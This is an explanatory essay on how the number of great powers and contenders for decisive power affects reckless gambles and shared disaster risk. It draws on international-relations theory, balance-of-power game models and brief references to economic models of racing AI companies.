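# How the number of actors able to gain decisive power affects the risk of reckless action

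## Contenders, decisive power and recklessness

Strategic competition is rivalry among actors, usually states, whose best course depends on what the others do. Scholars commonly classify it by the number of great powers, the most capable states. A system with one great power is unipolar, one with two is bipolar (the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War), and one with three or more is multipolar. Scholars disagree over which is the most peaceful. A separate question arises when a bold act, such as a surprise attack or a crash programme to build a new weapon, could quickly put one actor above all the rest. Does competition then grow more reckless when many actors could attempt such an act than when a few established great powers hold most of the power?

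### Great powers, contenders and actors able to cause a disaster

How the number of actors affects the risk of reckless action depends on which actors one counts. Decisive power is a lead so large that the other actors together could no longer resist its holder. A contender is an actor with a real chance of gaining decisive power by its own action. It does not have to be a great power or even a state. A shared disaster is an outcome, such as a large nuclear war, that harms every actor regardless of who caused it. There can be different numbers of great powers, contenders and actors able to cause a shared disaster.

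A bipolar world can have many contenders for decisive power. For example, two superpowers might hold nearly all the world's military strength while twenty ministries, companies and smaller states are each able to build a new kind of weapon. The first to finish could disarm everyone else, including the superpowers. If three of the twenty used a method that could go wrong and poison the planet, those three could cause a shared disaster, as could the superpowers with their existing arsenals.

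By the mid-1960s, the Cold War had two great powers but arguably no contender for decisive power. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes how both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability by then, meaning that enough of their weapons would survive a surprise attack to strike back. Each could wreck civilisation, but neither could safely disarm the other. Bostrom then imagines a technology that makes missile submarines easy to track. This could raise the number of contenders from none to two while the number of great powers stayed the same.

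He also imagines a technology that would let any five semi-skilled people spend a year making a germ that kills billions. Thousands of such teams could cause a shared disaster without bringing any of them closer to ruling the world.

| Situation | Great powers | Contenders | Actors able to cause a shared disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold War, once both sides could retaliate | 2 | none, or nearly none | at least 2 |
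| The same, with submarines easy to track | 2 | 2 | at least 2 |
| A new weapon within reach of twenty groups | 2 | 20 | 3 besides the superpowers |
| An easily made plague | any number | none | thousands |

Writers on these subjects often use a related term, decisive strategic advantage. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as superiority sufficient for complete world domination. This is a little stronger than decisive power, whose holder cannot be resisted but may not choose to rule. The superiority required also changes over time, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve nothing now. Domination may also require much greater superiority than destruction does.

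The difference between the power to dominate and the power to destroy matters because they attract different people. Hardly anyone wants to release a plague, so if plagues were easy to make, the danger would come from the rare exceptions and would grow with the number of people who had the means. Decisive power tempts actors with ordinary motives, such as ambition or fear of a rival. Bostrom illustrates the contrast with a nuclear first strike. A handful of actors able to launch one would not be very worrying if only one in a million would choose to, but they are worrying when the incentives would lead almost anyone in their place to strike.

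Even great powers are hard to count. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing*, a paper on the risks of different international systems, describes the emerging distribution of power as "unbalanced multipolarity". The Munich Security Conference sees signs of unipolar, bipolar, multipolar and nonpolar systems existing at the same time, with more actors able to influence major global issues. Contenders are probably even harder to count, because whether an actor has a real chance of success depends on technologies and plans that outsiders may not know about.

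### One gamble, worked through

Take an actor considering a bold act. With probability 0.3 the act wins decisive power, which is worth 1 to the winner. With probability 0.1 it causes a shared disaster, which costs each actor 2. Otherwise nothing changes. The actor's expected gain (the value of each outcome times its probability, added up) is

0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = +0.1

and an actor that looks only to itself should go ahead. The others have no share in the prize and a full share in the disaster. For N affected actors the total is 0.3 − 0.2N, which comes to −0.1 for two actors and −0.7 for five.

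A reckless act is a gamble that benefits the actor in expectation but does more harm than good across all affected actors. Even a careful planner with good figures may act recklessly. An act that is also bad for the planner is a mistake rather than a reckless act. Some frightening gambles are not reckless, because they would leave the affected actors better off overall. Bostrom separately classifies technologies that well-coordinated actors would still choose to use and that would destroy them through bad luck.

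N in the sum is the number of actors the disaster would hurt, and contenders may be only a small part of them. If it would hurt two hundred states, the total is −39.7, whether two or twenty of them could bid for decisive power. The sum also makes the gamble look better than it is, because it leaves out any loss to the others from living under the victor. If the second of two actors counted the first one's victory as a loss of 1, the total for the pair would fall from −0.1 to −0.4.

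Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) gives the traditional example of a polluter who weighs the direct costs of production but ignores the harm to people living near the smokestack. The polluter's private cost is lower than the cost to society, so the factory produces too much. In the gamble, the actor's own expected harm is 0.2 and the total is 0.2N, so the actor counts half of the expected harm when there are two actors and a fifth of it when there are five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the same effect among competing companies as a "hazard externality", with each company bearing only part of the risk that its own speed adds.

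The larger this externality is, the wider the range of gambles that are reckless. If the prize and the chance of winning are fixed, the gamble has positive expected value for the actor whenever the chance of disaster is below 0.15. It has positive expected value for two actors combined only below 0.075, and for five combined only below 0.03. Every gamble between the group's threshold and 0.15 is reckless, so a larger number of affected actors makes more gambles reckless even if nobody's behaviour changes.

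Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, gives the example of the American and German atomic projects in 1942, whose leaders had reason to think that the first working bomb would bring a decisive advantage in the war. Some of their physicists feared that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on earth. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, first thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run any risk of this. He later decided he would stop if the calculated chance were above roughly three in a million, and it came out slightly lower.

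Polborn expresses such attitudes as a single number, the highest ratio of disaster risk to winning chance that a player would accept. Compton's first reaction amounts to a ratio of zero. In the worked example the limit is 0.5, because the disaster is twice as bad as the prize is good. The gamble's ratio is only a third (0.1 to 0.3), so the player would accept it. But these probabilities are beliefs, so an actor can commit a reckless act while sincerely believing that it is safe for everyone. Polborn dismisses the precision of Compton's figure as "pure fantasy" and thinks that something like 1 percent may have been more realistic. Bostrom recounts that in 1954 American scientists expected 6 megatons from a hydrogen bomb test and got 15, because they had misjudged the effect of one isotope of lithium.

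The example also assumes, too generously, that holding back has no downside. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites President Kennedy's reported estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. With the payoffs above, no gamble at those odds would have a positive expected payoff, because even an actor certain to win if the disaster didn't happen would only break even at one in three. A leader who knowingly runs such a risk presumably fears the alternative more, like the leaders in another of that work's scenarios, who expect a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they refrain. Kennedy's estimate also concerns a confrontation between two established great powers, so having few actors does not rule out enormous gambles.

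### When more than one actor can gamble

So far one actor has chosen while the rest waited. Once several can act, each has to consider what the others will do. The standard tool for analysing this is the Nash equilibrium, which Nash (1951) defined in *Non-Cooperative Games* as a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is the best available while the others' stay fixed. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, offer a test: if all the players announced their choices at the same moment, nobody would want to reconsider.

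Suppose two actors can each take the gamble from the example, and the chances of disaster add up. If both bid, the probability of disaster is 0.2, and each still wins with probability 0.3. If neither bids, both get 0. If only one bids, it expects to gain 0.1 and the other expects to lose 0.2. If both bid, each expects 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1.

Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because an actor that expects the other to hold back can gain 0.1 by gambling. When both gamble, each gets −0.1, but an actor that withdrew alone would get −0.2 because it would still be exposed to a disaster caused by its rival and would have no chance at the prize. Both actors gambling is therefore the only equilibrium, even though both would prefer that neither gambled.

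Holt and Roth call such situations social dilemmas, and this one has the form of the best known, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their history of the game gives reason not to treat an equilibrium as a forecast. When Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood first ran it as an experiment at the Rand Corporation in January 1950, players often managed to cooperate to some degree, as they have in countless later experiments. The equilibrium does show that cooperation will be hard to maintain, since each player gains by abandoning it.

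The number of actors does not always predict whether they will act recklessly, because the same game can have both safe and disastrous equilibria. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that advance a dangerous technology under a shared risk of disaster. When the risk is high relative to the profit from going further, each company prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. The outcome then depends on trust, meaning each company's belief that its rival is rational and would ever stop. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing until disaster are both equilibria, so two companies with the same payoffs may end up in either one.

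### What a larger number changes

Increasing the number of contenders from two to twenty can change each one's incentives and therefore its behavior. It can also simply mean that more of them try to gain decisive power. The odds that an attempt succeeds can change too. They may fall if the other contenders resist together, or rise if the others are too divided to resist.

The running example shows how these effects interact. Many bidders cannot each have a 0.3 chance of winning, because their chances cannot total more than 1. Suppose instead that each bid still adds 0.1 to the chance of disaster, and that the bidders share the remaining probability equally, up to 0.3 each. A bid is worthwhile only if the chance of winning exceeds 0.2. Two bidders get 0.3 each and three get about 0.23 each, so a third bid is still worthwhile. A fourth bid would lower each bidder's chance to 0.15, so the fourth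 contender stays out. With twenty contenders, three bid and seventeen hold back. The typical contender is far more restrained than either of the original two, but the chance of disaster has risen from 0.2 to 0.3.

A different assumption about resistance reverses the result. Suppose that contenders hinder whoever makes a bid, and that each contender beyond the second lowers the chance of winning by 0.02. With eight contenders, a bid wins with probability 0.18 at most, which is too low for anyone to gain by bidding. Nobody bids, so the chance of disaster from this source is zero. If many contenders were instead so disorganised that a lone bid won half the time, a lone bidder's expected gain would triple, from 0.1 to 0.3.

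Economists who model races between AI companies disagree in much the same way. Polborn finds that exactly two competitors is the worst case, as long as the prize is small compared with the disaster, because with more rivals a slight loosening of safety is less likely to change who wins. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed and raises the risk of disaster. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though success itself has negative expected value. Gan's results resemble the case of the three bidders among twenty. If each company's research carries a fixed hazard, companies may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

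Polborn wrote one of the two conflicting papers alone and co-wrote the other, so the conflict comes from their assumptions. In his own model, restraint has no direct downside, and the least restrained competitor alone determines the risk. In the joint paper, safety and speed compete for the same scarce resources, and with more firms the industry as a whole devotes more of those resources to speed.

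## Whether two great powers are safer than several

Political scientists have argued since at least the 1960s about how the number of actors affects the risk of war, focusing mostly on great powers. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected wars to become rarer and less intense as the number of great powers rose above two. Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, restated his view that two great powers are safer than several, which he had defended in a 1964 article and a 1979 book. Some of their arguments concern leaders who knowingly gamble, and others concern leaders who misjudge the situation.

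The writers also mean different things by a stable system. Deutsch and Singer define stability as the probability that the system keeps its essential characteristics, that no single nation becomes dominant, that most members survive and that no large-scale war occurs. Mearsheimer (1990), in *Back to the Future*, defines it as the absence of wars and major crises. When interests conflict, Waltz worries more about an absence of crises than about crises, because a crisis shows that some state is resisting a change that another is trying to make. He would therefore think fairly well of a system that went through twenty years of confrontation without a war, which Mearsheimer would consider fairly unstable.

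### The case for several powers

Deutsch and Singer start from the number of pairs among n powers, n(n−1)/2, which is 1 for two powers and 10 for five. With only two powers, every dispute is between the same two states. Among five, two states that compete over trade may need each other's help in a border dispute, and these cross-cutting ties make it harder for the whole system to split into two hostile camps.

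Deutsch and Singer also argue that adding powers reduces the attention each can give to any one rival. If each of n powers divides its attention equally among the others, each rival gets a share of 1/(n−1), which is all of it when there are two powers and a quarter when there are five. Deutsch and Singer assume that a state has to give a rival some minimum share of its attention before it moves towards armed conflict. If the minimum were 20 percent, for example, each of five powers would have enough attention for a conflict with any of the others, but each of seven would not, because it could give each rival only about 17 percent.

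The conclusion depends heavily on that threshold. Suppose there is no threshold and the risk of war between two powers is proportional to the attention they give each other. With five powers, each pair is a quarter as dangerous as the single pair in a bipolar world, but there are ten pairs, so the total risk is two and a half times as high. For extra powers to make the world safer, the risk in each pair has to fall faster than attention does. This could happen if war requires both sides to be preoccupied with each other, so that the risk depends on the product of their shares of attention.

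| Great powers | Pairs | Attention per rival | Total risk if proportional to attention | Total risk if proportional to both shares multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 21 | 17% | 3.5 | 0.58 |

The argument also assumes that states divide their attention equally among the other powers, which is doubtful. Europe had six great powers before 1914, but France gave Germany more than a fifth of its attention. States watch most closely whatever frightens them, and one alarming state can preoccupy all its neighbours at once. The argument also has little bearing on recklessness, because it concerns how often states will quarrel rather than whether a state in a quarrel will take risks that endanger everyone else.

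In Deutsch and Singer's model, even multipolar systems eventually destroy themselves, although tight bipolar systems appear substantially less stable in both the short and the long run. Deutsch and Singer hoped that the shift towards more powers in the 1960s would allow time to build a more dependable order, if governments could slow or control the spread of nuclear weapons.

*Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability* (1966) contrasts the traditional view that several powers are more stable than two with arms-control theorists' view that each new independent nuclear power threatens stability. The two views are compatible if the first is about the number of great powers and the second is about the number of nuclear arsenals. More great powers might make it easier to restrain an ambitious state, while more nuclear arsenals give more actors the means to cause a shared disaster.

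### The case for two powers

Waltz begins with anarchy, meaning that no authority above states holds a monopoly of legitimate force. Each state has to provide for its own security, and the weapons it buys for defence alarm its neighbours, who arm in turn. This happens with any number of powers, but Waltz thinks two powers manage the resulting dangers better than several do.

One argument that two great powers are safer than several is that each knows who threatens it and who will have to respond. Waltz compares President Truman's position when North Korea invaded the South in 1950 with that of British prime minister Neville Chamberlain during the Czechoslovak crisis of 1938. Chamberlain could describe the crisis as a quarrel among faraway people of whom the British knew nothing, but Truman could not say the same of Korea, because any Soviet gain looked like an American loss and no other state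 could take America's place.

With several powers, an ambitious leader can hope that the others will fail to unite. Waltz says that the German chancellor Bethmann Hollweg hoped for this before the First World War, and Hitler before the Second. Waltz (2000) adds that as the number of states grows, uncertainty about their strength multiplies, and that the strength and cohesion of coalitions are hard to estimate.

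A leader who acts on this hope may be reckless or merely mistaken, depending on the true odds. In the gamble from the previous section, with a 0.1 chance of disaster, a bid benefits the leader only if the chance of winning is above 0.2. Suppose a leader believes the chance is 0.3 because the other powers are divided. If they would in fact unite and cut it to 0.1, the bid is a mistake, because it is bad for the leader as well as the group. It is reckless if the powers are divided and the chance is 0.3, because the leader then benefits while the group is harmed. The uncertainty Waltz describes makes mistakes more likely. Real division among the other powers increases what a leader can expect to gain from a reckless bid, and more information would not prevent such bids.

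Waltz's other main reason is that the leading states in a bipolar world can do without their allies. Before 1914 the members of each European alliance were roughly equal, so none could risk letting a partner be beaten. Waltz contrasts Germany's dependence on Austria-Hungary with the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain and France attacked Egypt and left the United States to respond after the fact. The United States dissociated itself from the attack and put heavy financial pressure on one of them. It could do this because Britain and France needed the United States for their security much more than it needed them.

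Waltz concludes from this that states have less freedom in choosing a strategy when they can easily change partners, because each has to satisfy its present allies and appeal to possible new ones. When alliances are fixed, the leading state can design its strategy mainly to deal with its chief opponent. Waltz also expects great powers to be larger and more self-sufficient when there are fewer of them, which gives them fewer economic interests to quarrel over.

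### Overreaction and miscalculation

Waltz accepts that two powers that watch each other closely are liable to overreact, but he considers miscalculation, the corresponding danger among several powers, the greater evil. He argues that miscalculation can let a threat grow until it brings the great powers to war, while overreaction at worst wastes money on arms and perhaps leads to limited wars.

Waltz also thinks that a bipolar world partly corrects its own excesses, because the benefits of a measured response are clearest and the penalties for irresponsible behaviour greatest when two hostile states overshadow all others. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union were inexperienced in world politics and known for impulsive behaviour, yet were cautious in the cases that mattered most. This part of his argument bears most directly on recklessness because it concerns how a leader's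 incentives change when the consequences of a gamble fall directly on the leader's own state.

Waltz's ranking of the two failures leaves out much of the harm from overreaction. A war that is limited for a superpower may devastate the country where it is fought. If the superpower gains a little and the local population loses a great deal, starting the war is reckless. A bipolar world could therefore have fewer great-power wars and still have many reckless acts. Overreaction also may not stay limited, since the Cuban missile crisis occurred even though each superpower knew who its opponent was.

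Some of Waltz's sympathisers doubt that bipolarity causes overreaction. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, argue that superpowers have little reason to spend heavily on small allies whose loss would barely affect the balance of power, so bipolarity should lead to limited commitments. They attribute the excesses of the Cold War more to domestic politics and mistaken beliefs than to bipolarity, which they call "an ameliorator rather than a panacea".

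### Unequal powers and a middle position

The number of great powers does not show how equal they are. Mearsheimer attributes Europe's peace after 1945 to its two poles, their rough military equality and their nuclear arsenals. He blames the violence of earlier centuries on multipolarity combined with frequent imbalances of power. Individual wars had their own causes, but he thinks the distribution of power allowed those causes to lead to war. By his figures, the two world wars killed some 50 million Europeans, while the two European conflicts between 1945 and 1990 probably killed no more than 15,000 people.

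Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) ranks bipolar systems as the most peaceful, multipolar systems with roughly equal powers next, and "unbalanced" multipolar systems as the most dangerous. In an unbalanced system, one state is strong enough to make a bid for domination of its region, so it is a contender or close to becoming one. The worst case therefore has several great powers but perhaps only one contender, and the danger comes partly from the others' fear of it.

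To count as a pole in Mearsheimer's sense, a state needs a reasonable chance of defending itself without help against the strongest state in the system. A state can meet that standard without being a contender for decisive power.

In 1966, Richard Rosecrance proposed "bi-multipolarity" as a compromise between a world of two powers and a world of many. He thought that the rivalry between two powers alone would be too intense, while many powers would have more conflicts, with less predictable outcomes. Under his proposal, two leading powers would restrain conflicts among the other states, and those states would mediate between the two leaders. This combines the advantages of both systems in theory, but it requires the leaders to cooperate in restraining others while they compete with each other. They could also recruit the lesser powers as clients instead of accepting them as mediators.

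### How multipolar alliances failed in 1914 and the 1930s

Waltz's theory predicts that states in multipolar systems will make one of two opposite errors, but not which one. Christensen and Snyder call these errors chain-ganging and buck-passing. In chain-ganging, a state follows a reckless ally into war because it believes it could not remain secure if the ally were defeated. In buck-passing, a state leaves others to stop an aggressor, either to avoid the burden or because it expects to be relatively stronger after the others have exhausted themselves.

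They argue that the deciding factor is whether leaders believe attack or defence has the advantage. If attackers win quickly, an ally may collapse before help arrives, so states promise immediate and unconditional support. If defenders have the advantage, an ally can probably hold out alone, and even a victorious aggressor will be too weak to be an immediate danger, so waiting seems safe.

In 1914 leaders generally believed in quick victories. Germany's Schlieffen Plan called for a knockout blow against France, then a campaign against Russia. An earlier German strategist, the elder Moltke, had planned a limited attack on Russia while German troops held a defensive line in the west, which might have confined a war to eastern Europe. Schlieffen thought the French would break through that line, so he planned to disarm them first. This meant that any war in the east would immediately involve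 all the continental powers. The plan also left fewer German troops facing Russia, which made Germany more dependent on Austria-Hungary and more willing to take risks to preserve it.

France had similar fears. Russia had given it only lukewarm support during the Moroccan crisis of 1911, and French leaders decided to tighten the alliance, whatever it took. They were more afraid that Russia would abandon them in a war with Germany than that it would pull them into a Balkan war. Some French officials even thought it desirable for a war to begin in the Balkans, since Russia would then be sure to fight. In November 1912, after Austria-Hungary had mobilised part of its army, a Russian review found stocks so low that the country could not fight. Raymond Poincaré, soon to be president of France, nevertheless told the Russian ambassador that France would go to war if Russia did. The French defence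 minister complained to Russia's military attaché that Russia's response to Austria-Hungary had been too weak.

France was urging Russia to be bolder, so this evidence fits an unconditional alliance better than a reluctant state dragged along by its ally. *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) goes further, arguing that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed and that chain-ganging did not cause the First World War. It draws on newer research into the war's origins and how allies restrain each other. If it is right, 1914 is weaker evidence for Waltz's claim that equal allies cannot control one another.

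By the late 1930s the prevailing belief had reversed, and leaders who remembered the trenches expected conquest to be slow and difficult. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead in opposing Germany. Some British and French leaders hoped that Germany and the Soviet Union would hold each other in check or fight to the finish. Stalin said in March 1939 that the Soviet Union would not take risks for other countries' benefit. Hitler was able to take his targets one at a time.

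According to Christensen and Snyder, both beliefs were almost exactly wrong. Military technology favoured the defender in 1914 and was much more favourable to the attacker in the late 1930s. They suggest leaders relied on lessons from the last major war. Another possible reason is that generals, who tend to prefer offensive plans, had more independence from civilian governments before 1914.

They also consider rival explanations for the change. They argue that ideological distrust between France and the Soviet Union can't explain it, because republican France had allied closely with autocratic Russia before 1914. The lack of a Soviet-German border can't explain it either, since Stalin still stood aside after he gained one in September 1939. They are less sure whether leaders avoided tight alliances because they blamed such alliances for the First World War. They found little evidence for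 this, but it hadn't been a major focus of their research.

Their theory is plausible, but it is built around the two cases it explains, so a fair test would need others. In *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, Richey applies it to the current rivalry between the United States and China. Because defence has the advantage in that region, Richey thinks American allies are more likely to pass the buck than to follow one another into war.

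Both failures combine error with conflicting interests. Leaders in 1914 and 1938 misjudged the military balance, and better judgement would have removed some of the danger. But a leader who knowingly backs a risky ally endangers many other countries for one state's security. Buck-passing is cautious for the state that does it, but it improves an aggressor's odds. It persists even among well-informed states because whoever resists bears the full burden while all the others share the benefit.

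### Nuclear weapons and the Cold War peace

The main evidence that two great powers are safer than several is that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. But nuclear weapons appeared at almost the same time as the bipolar order, and either could explain the peace. Mearsheimer thinks both mattered substantially, but that nobody can say precisely how much each contributed. He also acknowledges that multipolar Europe went without a major war from 1815 to 1853 and again from 1871 to 1914, each time for almost as long as the Cold War had lasted when he was writing. He answers that relations among the powers deteriorated towards the end of both periods, whereas the Cold War became steadily more stable. Statistical studies of longer periods try to separate the effects of bipolarity and nuclear weapons.

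Waltz largely concedes the objection. He finds it hard to believe that bipolarity alone explains the peace, and says that one of the Cold War crises might well have led to war in an earlier age. He treats nuclear weapons as a separate force for peace alongside bipolarity. With conventional weapons, a country can sensibly attack if it thinks it will probably succeed. Against a nuclear power, it would have to be certain of success, because even a small chance of retaliation means that it could lose everything.

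This reply preserves Waltz's explanation of the Cold War, but it makes the number of great powers much less important. He says the probability of major war among nuclear states "approaches zero", and he doesn't limit this claim to pairs of states. Five powers with secure arsenals should then be nearly as safe as two. According to an essay published by E-International Relations, after his 1979 book Waltz came to regard nuclear weapons as the world's greatest force for peace, though he still thought the distribution of power created pressure to balance.

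Mearsheimer thinks the number still matters. In 1990 he considered what would happen if both superpowers withdrew from central Europe and left five major powers there. The best of his four scenarios was a well-managed spread of nuclear weapons, and he expected even that to be more dangerous than the Cold War. The scenario has never had a clean test, because American forces stayed in Europe.

Waltz's nuclear argument holds only while no state can destroy its opponents' arsenals in a first strike. In the nuclear peace he describes, therefore, no state is able to gain decisive power, whether there are two great powers or five.

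### When the contenders are not great powers

Nearly all these arguments are based on the assumption that any bid for dominance will come from a great power. They work differently if the contenders are small states, companies or government laboratories. Deutsch and Singer think that dividing attention among more rivals promotes peace because it leaves less hostility for any one of them. But a contender secretly building a decisive weapon benefits when nobody is watching closely, so having more contenders could let more of them escape notice.

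Waltz's claim about clear responsibility is similarly limited. Neither superpower can leave it to anyone else to restrain the other. But if the danger comes from a third party, each can hope the other will deal with it, so buck-passing is possible even in a bipolar world. His argument about allies is limited too. The United States could discipline Britain and France in 1956 because losing their support would not have endangered it. An ally about to gain decisive power would be far harder to discipline, since its defection could decide who prevailed.

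Christensen and Snyder's emphasis on beliefs applies more easily to contenders for decisive power than their predictions about alliances do. Any actor that expects a bold attack to win quickly has a reason to act early, whatever its size. Christensen and Snyder based their alliance predictions on states that needed one another's armies, but a contender with a decisive weapon may not need allies.

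## Whether rivals combine against a bid for dominance

Balancing means arming or allying against an actor that might come to dominate. It gives an actor seeking dominance more reason for caution the more rivals it has, because it has to beat everyone who joins against it. Suppose the stronger side always wins. If two states have strengths of 51 and 49, the first can conquer the second, and there is no one else to stop it. If three states have strengths of 40, 35 and 25, the strongest can beat either of the others alone but loses to the two together, 60 to 40. Each of the other two would also lose if its rivals combined against it.

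A state can defeat all the others together only if it holds more than half of the total strength, which becomes less likely as the number of states rises. If every way of dividing the total among n states were equally likely, the chance that one of them had more than half would be n/2ⁿ⁻¹. That is 100 percent for two states, 75 percent for three, 31 percent for five and 2 percent for ten. Real strength is not divided at random, but the formula shows how much protection a larger number of states could give if all the rivals combined.

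The protection also depends on decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in strength raises the chance of winning. If a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, the state with 40 beats the other two 40 percent of the time. Suppose a bid also carries a 0.1 chance of a disaster in which the bidder loses 2, as in the first section's gamble. The bidder then expects 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2, minus its expected loss from defeat, which happens in the remaining half of cases. It will hold back only if it would lose more than 0.4 in a defeat, or two-fifths of what victory is worth. A coalition that is only stronger than the bidder may therefore not deter it if it expects to survive defeat.

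### Why two strong states may spare a weak one

In the 40/35/25 example, any two of the states can also conquer the third. Game theorists have tried to explain why they might not. *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (Wagner 1986) and *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook 1986) model states that compete for a fixed kind of resource, which is also their military strength. In Niou and Ordeshook's version, leaders want as much of it as possible but put their country's survival first. A winning coalition is a group with more than half of the total resources, and a state that loses all its resources is eliminated.

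There are two kinds of stability in these models. Van Belle (1998), in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, explains that a system is stable when every state can guarantee its own survival, and "resource stable" when every state can also keep what it has. In a system that is stable but not resource stable, states may lose territory and wealth but still survive.

The weak state is protected because its enemies can foresee what would happen after they destroyed it. Suppose the states with 40 and 35 plan to divide the third state's 25 evenly. They would end up with 52.5 and 47.5, and the stronger could then conquer its former partner. The state with 35 foresees this and refuses. The only division that leaves both partners safe gives 10 to the state with 40 and 15 to the state with 35, so that each ends with exactly 50, but either might break the agreement halfway through. The argument depends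 on Niou and Ordeshook's assumption that leaders think ahead about the situations their alliances will create.

This helps explain two of Wagner's more surprising conclusions, that conflict of interest promotes stability and that a greater ability to make binding agreements may reduce it. The weak state survives partly because the two stronger states cannot trust each other. If they could bind themselves never to attack each other, they could safely divide the third.

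A threatened state can also survive by giving up some of its strength. In the example, the state with 25 could give 10 to the state with 40, leaving strengths of 50, 35 and 15. The recipient would then equal the other two combined, so it could neither lose to them nor beat them. The state with 35 would not help the recipient take more, because any further gain would give the recipient a majority. The weakest state would lose 10 instead of everything, whereas raising the state with 35 to 50 would have required giving up 15.

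Wagner credits Robert Powell and Emerson Niou with pointing out that a victim would prefer such a transfer, but adds that this holds only if the other attacker has no chance to respond before the transfer is complete. If the other attacker can make a counter-offer, it and the victim will prefer to join forces against the intended recipient. Concessions are also more dangerous when decisiveness is high, meaning that small changes in resources greatly alter the military odds. In a two-state model by Fearon, a series of concessions under high decisiveness ends with the weaker state nearly or completely eliminated, while under lower decisiveness it leads to a stable division.

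Some states are useless as allies. If four states have strengths of 40, 35, 20 and 5, any two of the three larger ones have a majority, and adding the smallest never turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The larger states can therefore divide up the smallest without endangering themselves, as long as none of them ends up with more than half of the total strength. This cannot happen among three states that each hold less than half, because any two of them have a majority, which makes each state a valuable ally to both of the others.

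That may be partly why Wagner finds three to be the most stable number, as he defines stability, although systems of two, four or five can also be stable. If the stronger side always wins, two states are safe only if they are exactly equal. A third state makes many unequal distributions of power safe as well. A fourth or fifth makes it harder for anyone to dominate the whole system but may leave its smallest members expendable. Wagner also finds at least one distribution in each type of system that produces peace as well as survival, and the more stable of these are unequal, such as 50, 35 and 15.

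*System stability and the balance of power* (Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, 1989) likewise concludes that both kinds of stability are possible among any number of countries. *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1990) reaches a similar result without any outside mechanism to enforce agreements, and claims only to have found one "abstract" world in which anarchy yields stability. So the models show that self-interest can be enough to restrain a state seeking dominance, but not that it usually is. Wagner's constant-sum systems also can't represent a shared disaster, because whatever one state loses another gains. They can therefore show that a bid for dominance would fail, but not how much harm the failed bid would do.

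### Copeland's theory of declining powers

In the examples so far, states gain or lose strength only through conquest or concession. Copeland argues in a volume of *Cornell Studies in Security Affairs* (2000) that the main cause of major wars is fear of future decline. A rising state should wait, since it will be able to get what it wants more easily later. A dominant military power that expects to decline has a reason to fight while it can still win, and the reason is stronger if the decline looks deep and inevitable. In Copeland's theory, even rational leaders who want only security can have this reason to fight, because they cannot be sure what their rivals will intend once those rivals are stronger.

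The number of great powers determines how strong a declining state must be before it can attack. With several powers, Copeland thinks major war is likely only if the declining state has a significant military lead. With two, it can attack when it is roughly equal to its rival, and sometimes even when it is weaker, because it faces one opponent instead of a possible coalition. It also has fewer alternatives to war, since no third power is large enough for an alliance to make up for the decline.

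In a bipolar system, a state that has 51 percent of total power but expects to have 45 percent in ten years can win a war now and would lose one then. Among three powers, however, if a state with 40 percent that expects to fall to 34 percent attacks now, the other two can defeat it together. If it waits, it could still form a majority with either of them, provided neither passes half.

Copeland's bipolar cases are Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs. Each pair went to war when the two sides were essentially equal. His main multipolar case is Germany, which fought several great powers in both world wars. According to figures he cites, Germany was almost as powerful in 1914 as Britain, Russia and France combined, and almost twice as strong in 1939–40 as France and Britain combined. He says its leaders started both wars only after they saw that Germany was declining,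 and that declining powers also brought on seven major wars before 1900.

Waltz reached the opposite conclusion about numbers, because he thought two great powers would be less likely to misjudge who would resist them. Copeland objects that the number of great powers cannot explain why a particular system moves from peace to war, since that number is the same before and after. Their arguments concern different dangers, so both could be partly right. A bipolar world might have fewer wars caused by miscalculation and more wars that a frightened leader starts deliberately.

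Most of Copeland's evidence comes from wars that happened. Copeland also examines Cold War crises that stopped short of war, and says that in the key early ones the state that foresaw its own decline began the dangerous period. A fair test also needs declining powers that stayed at peace, such as the Soviet Union in the late 1980s. It was one of two great powers and was losing ground quickly, but it did not attack the United States. Nuclear weapons may explain this.

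Copeland's theory also changes how one should read the coalition models. By the figures he cites, Germany in 1914 had nearly half of the combined strength of the four main European powers. In the example of 50, 35 and 15, that position is safe and nobody has a reason to fight, but Copeland considers it dangerous if the state expects to lose it. The full theory by Ordeshook, Niou and Rose goes beyond this example and includes economic growth, preventive war, the costs of war and geography.

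### Models in which strength shifts

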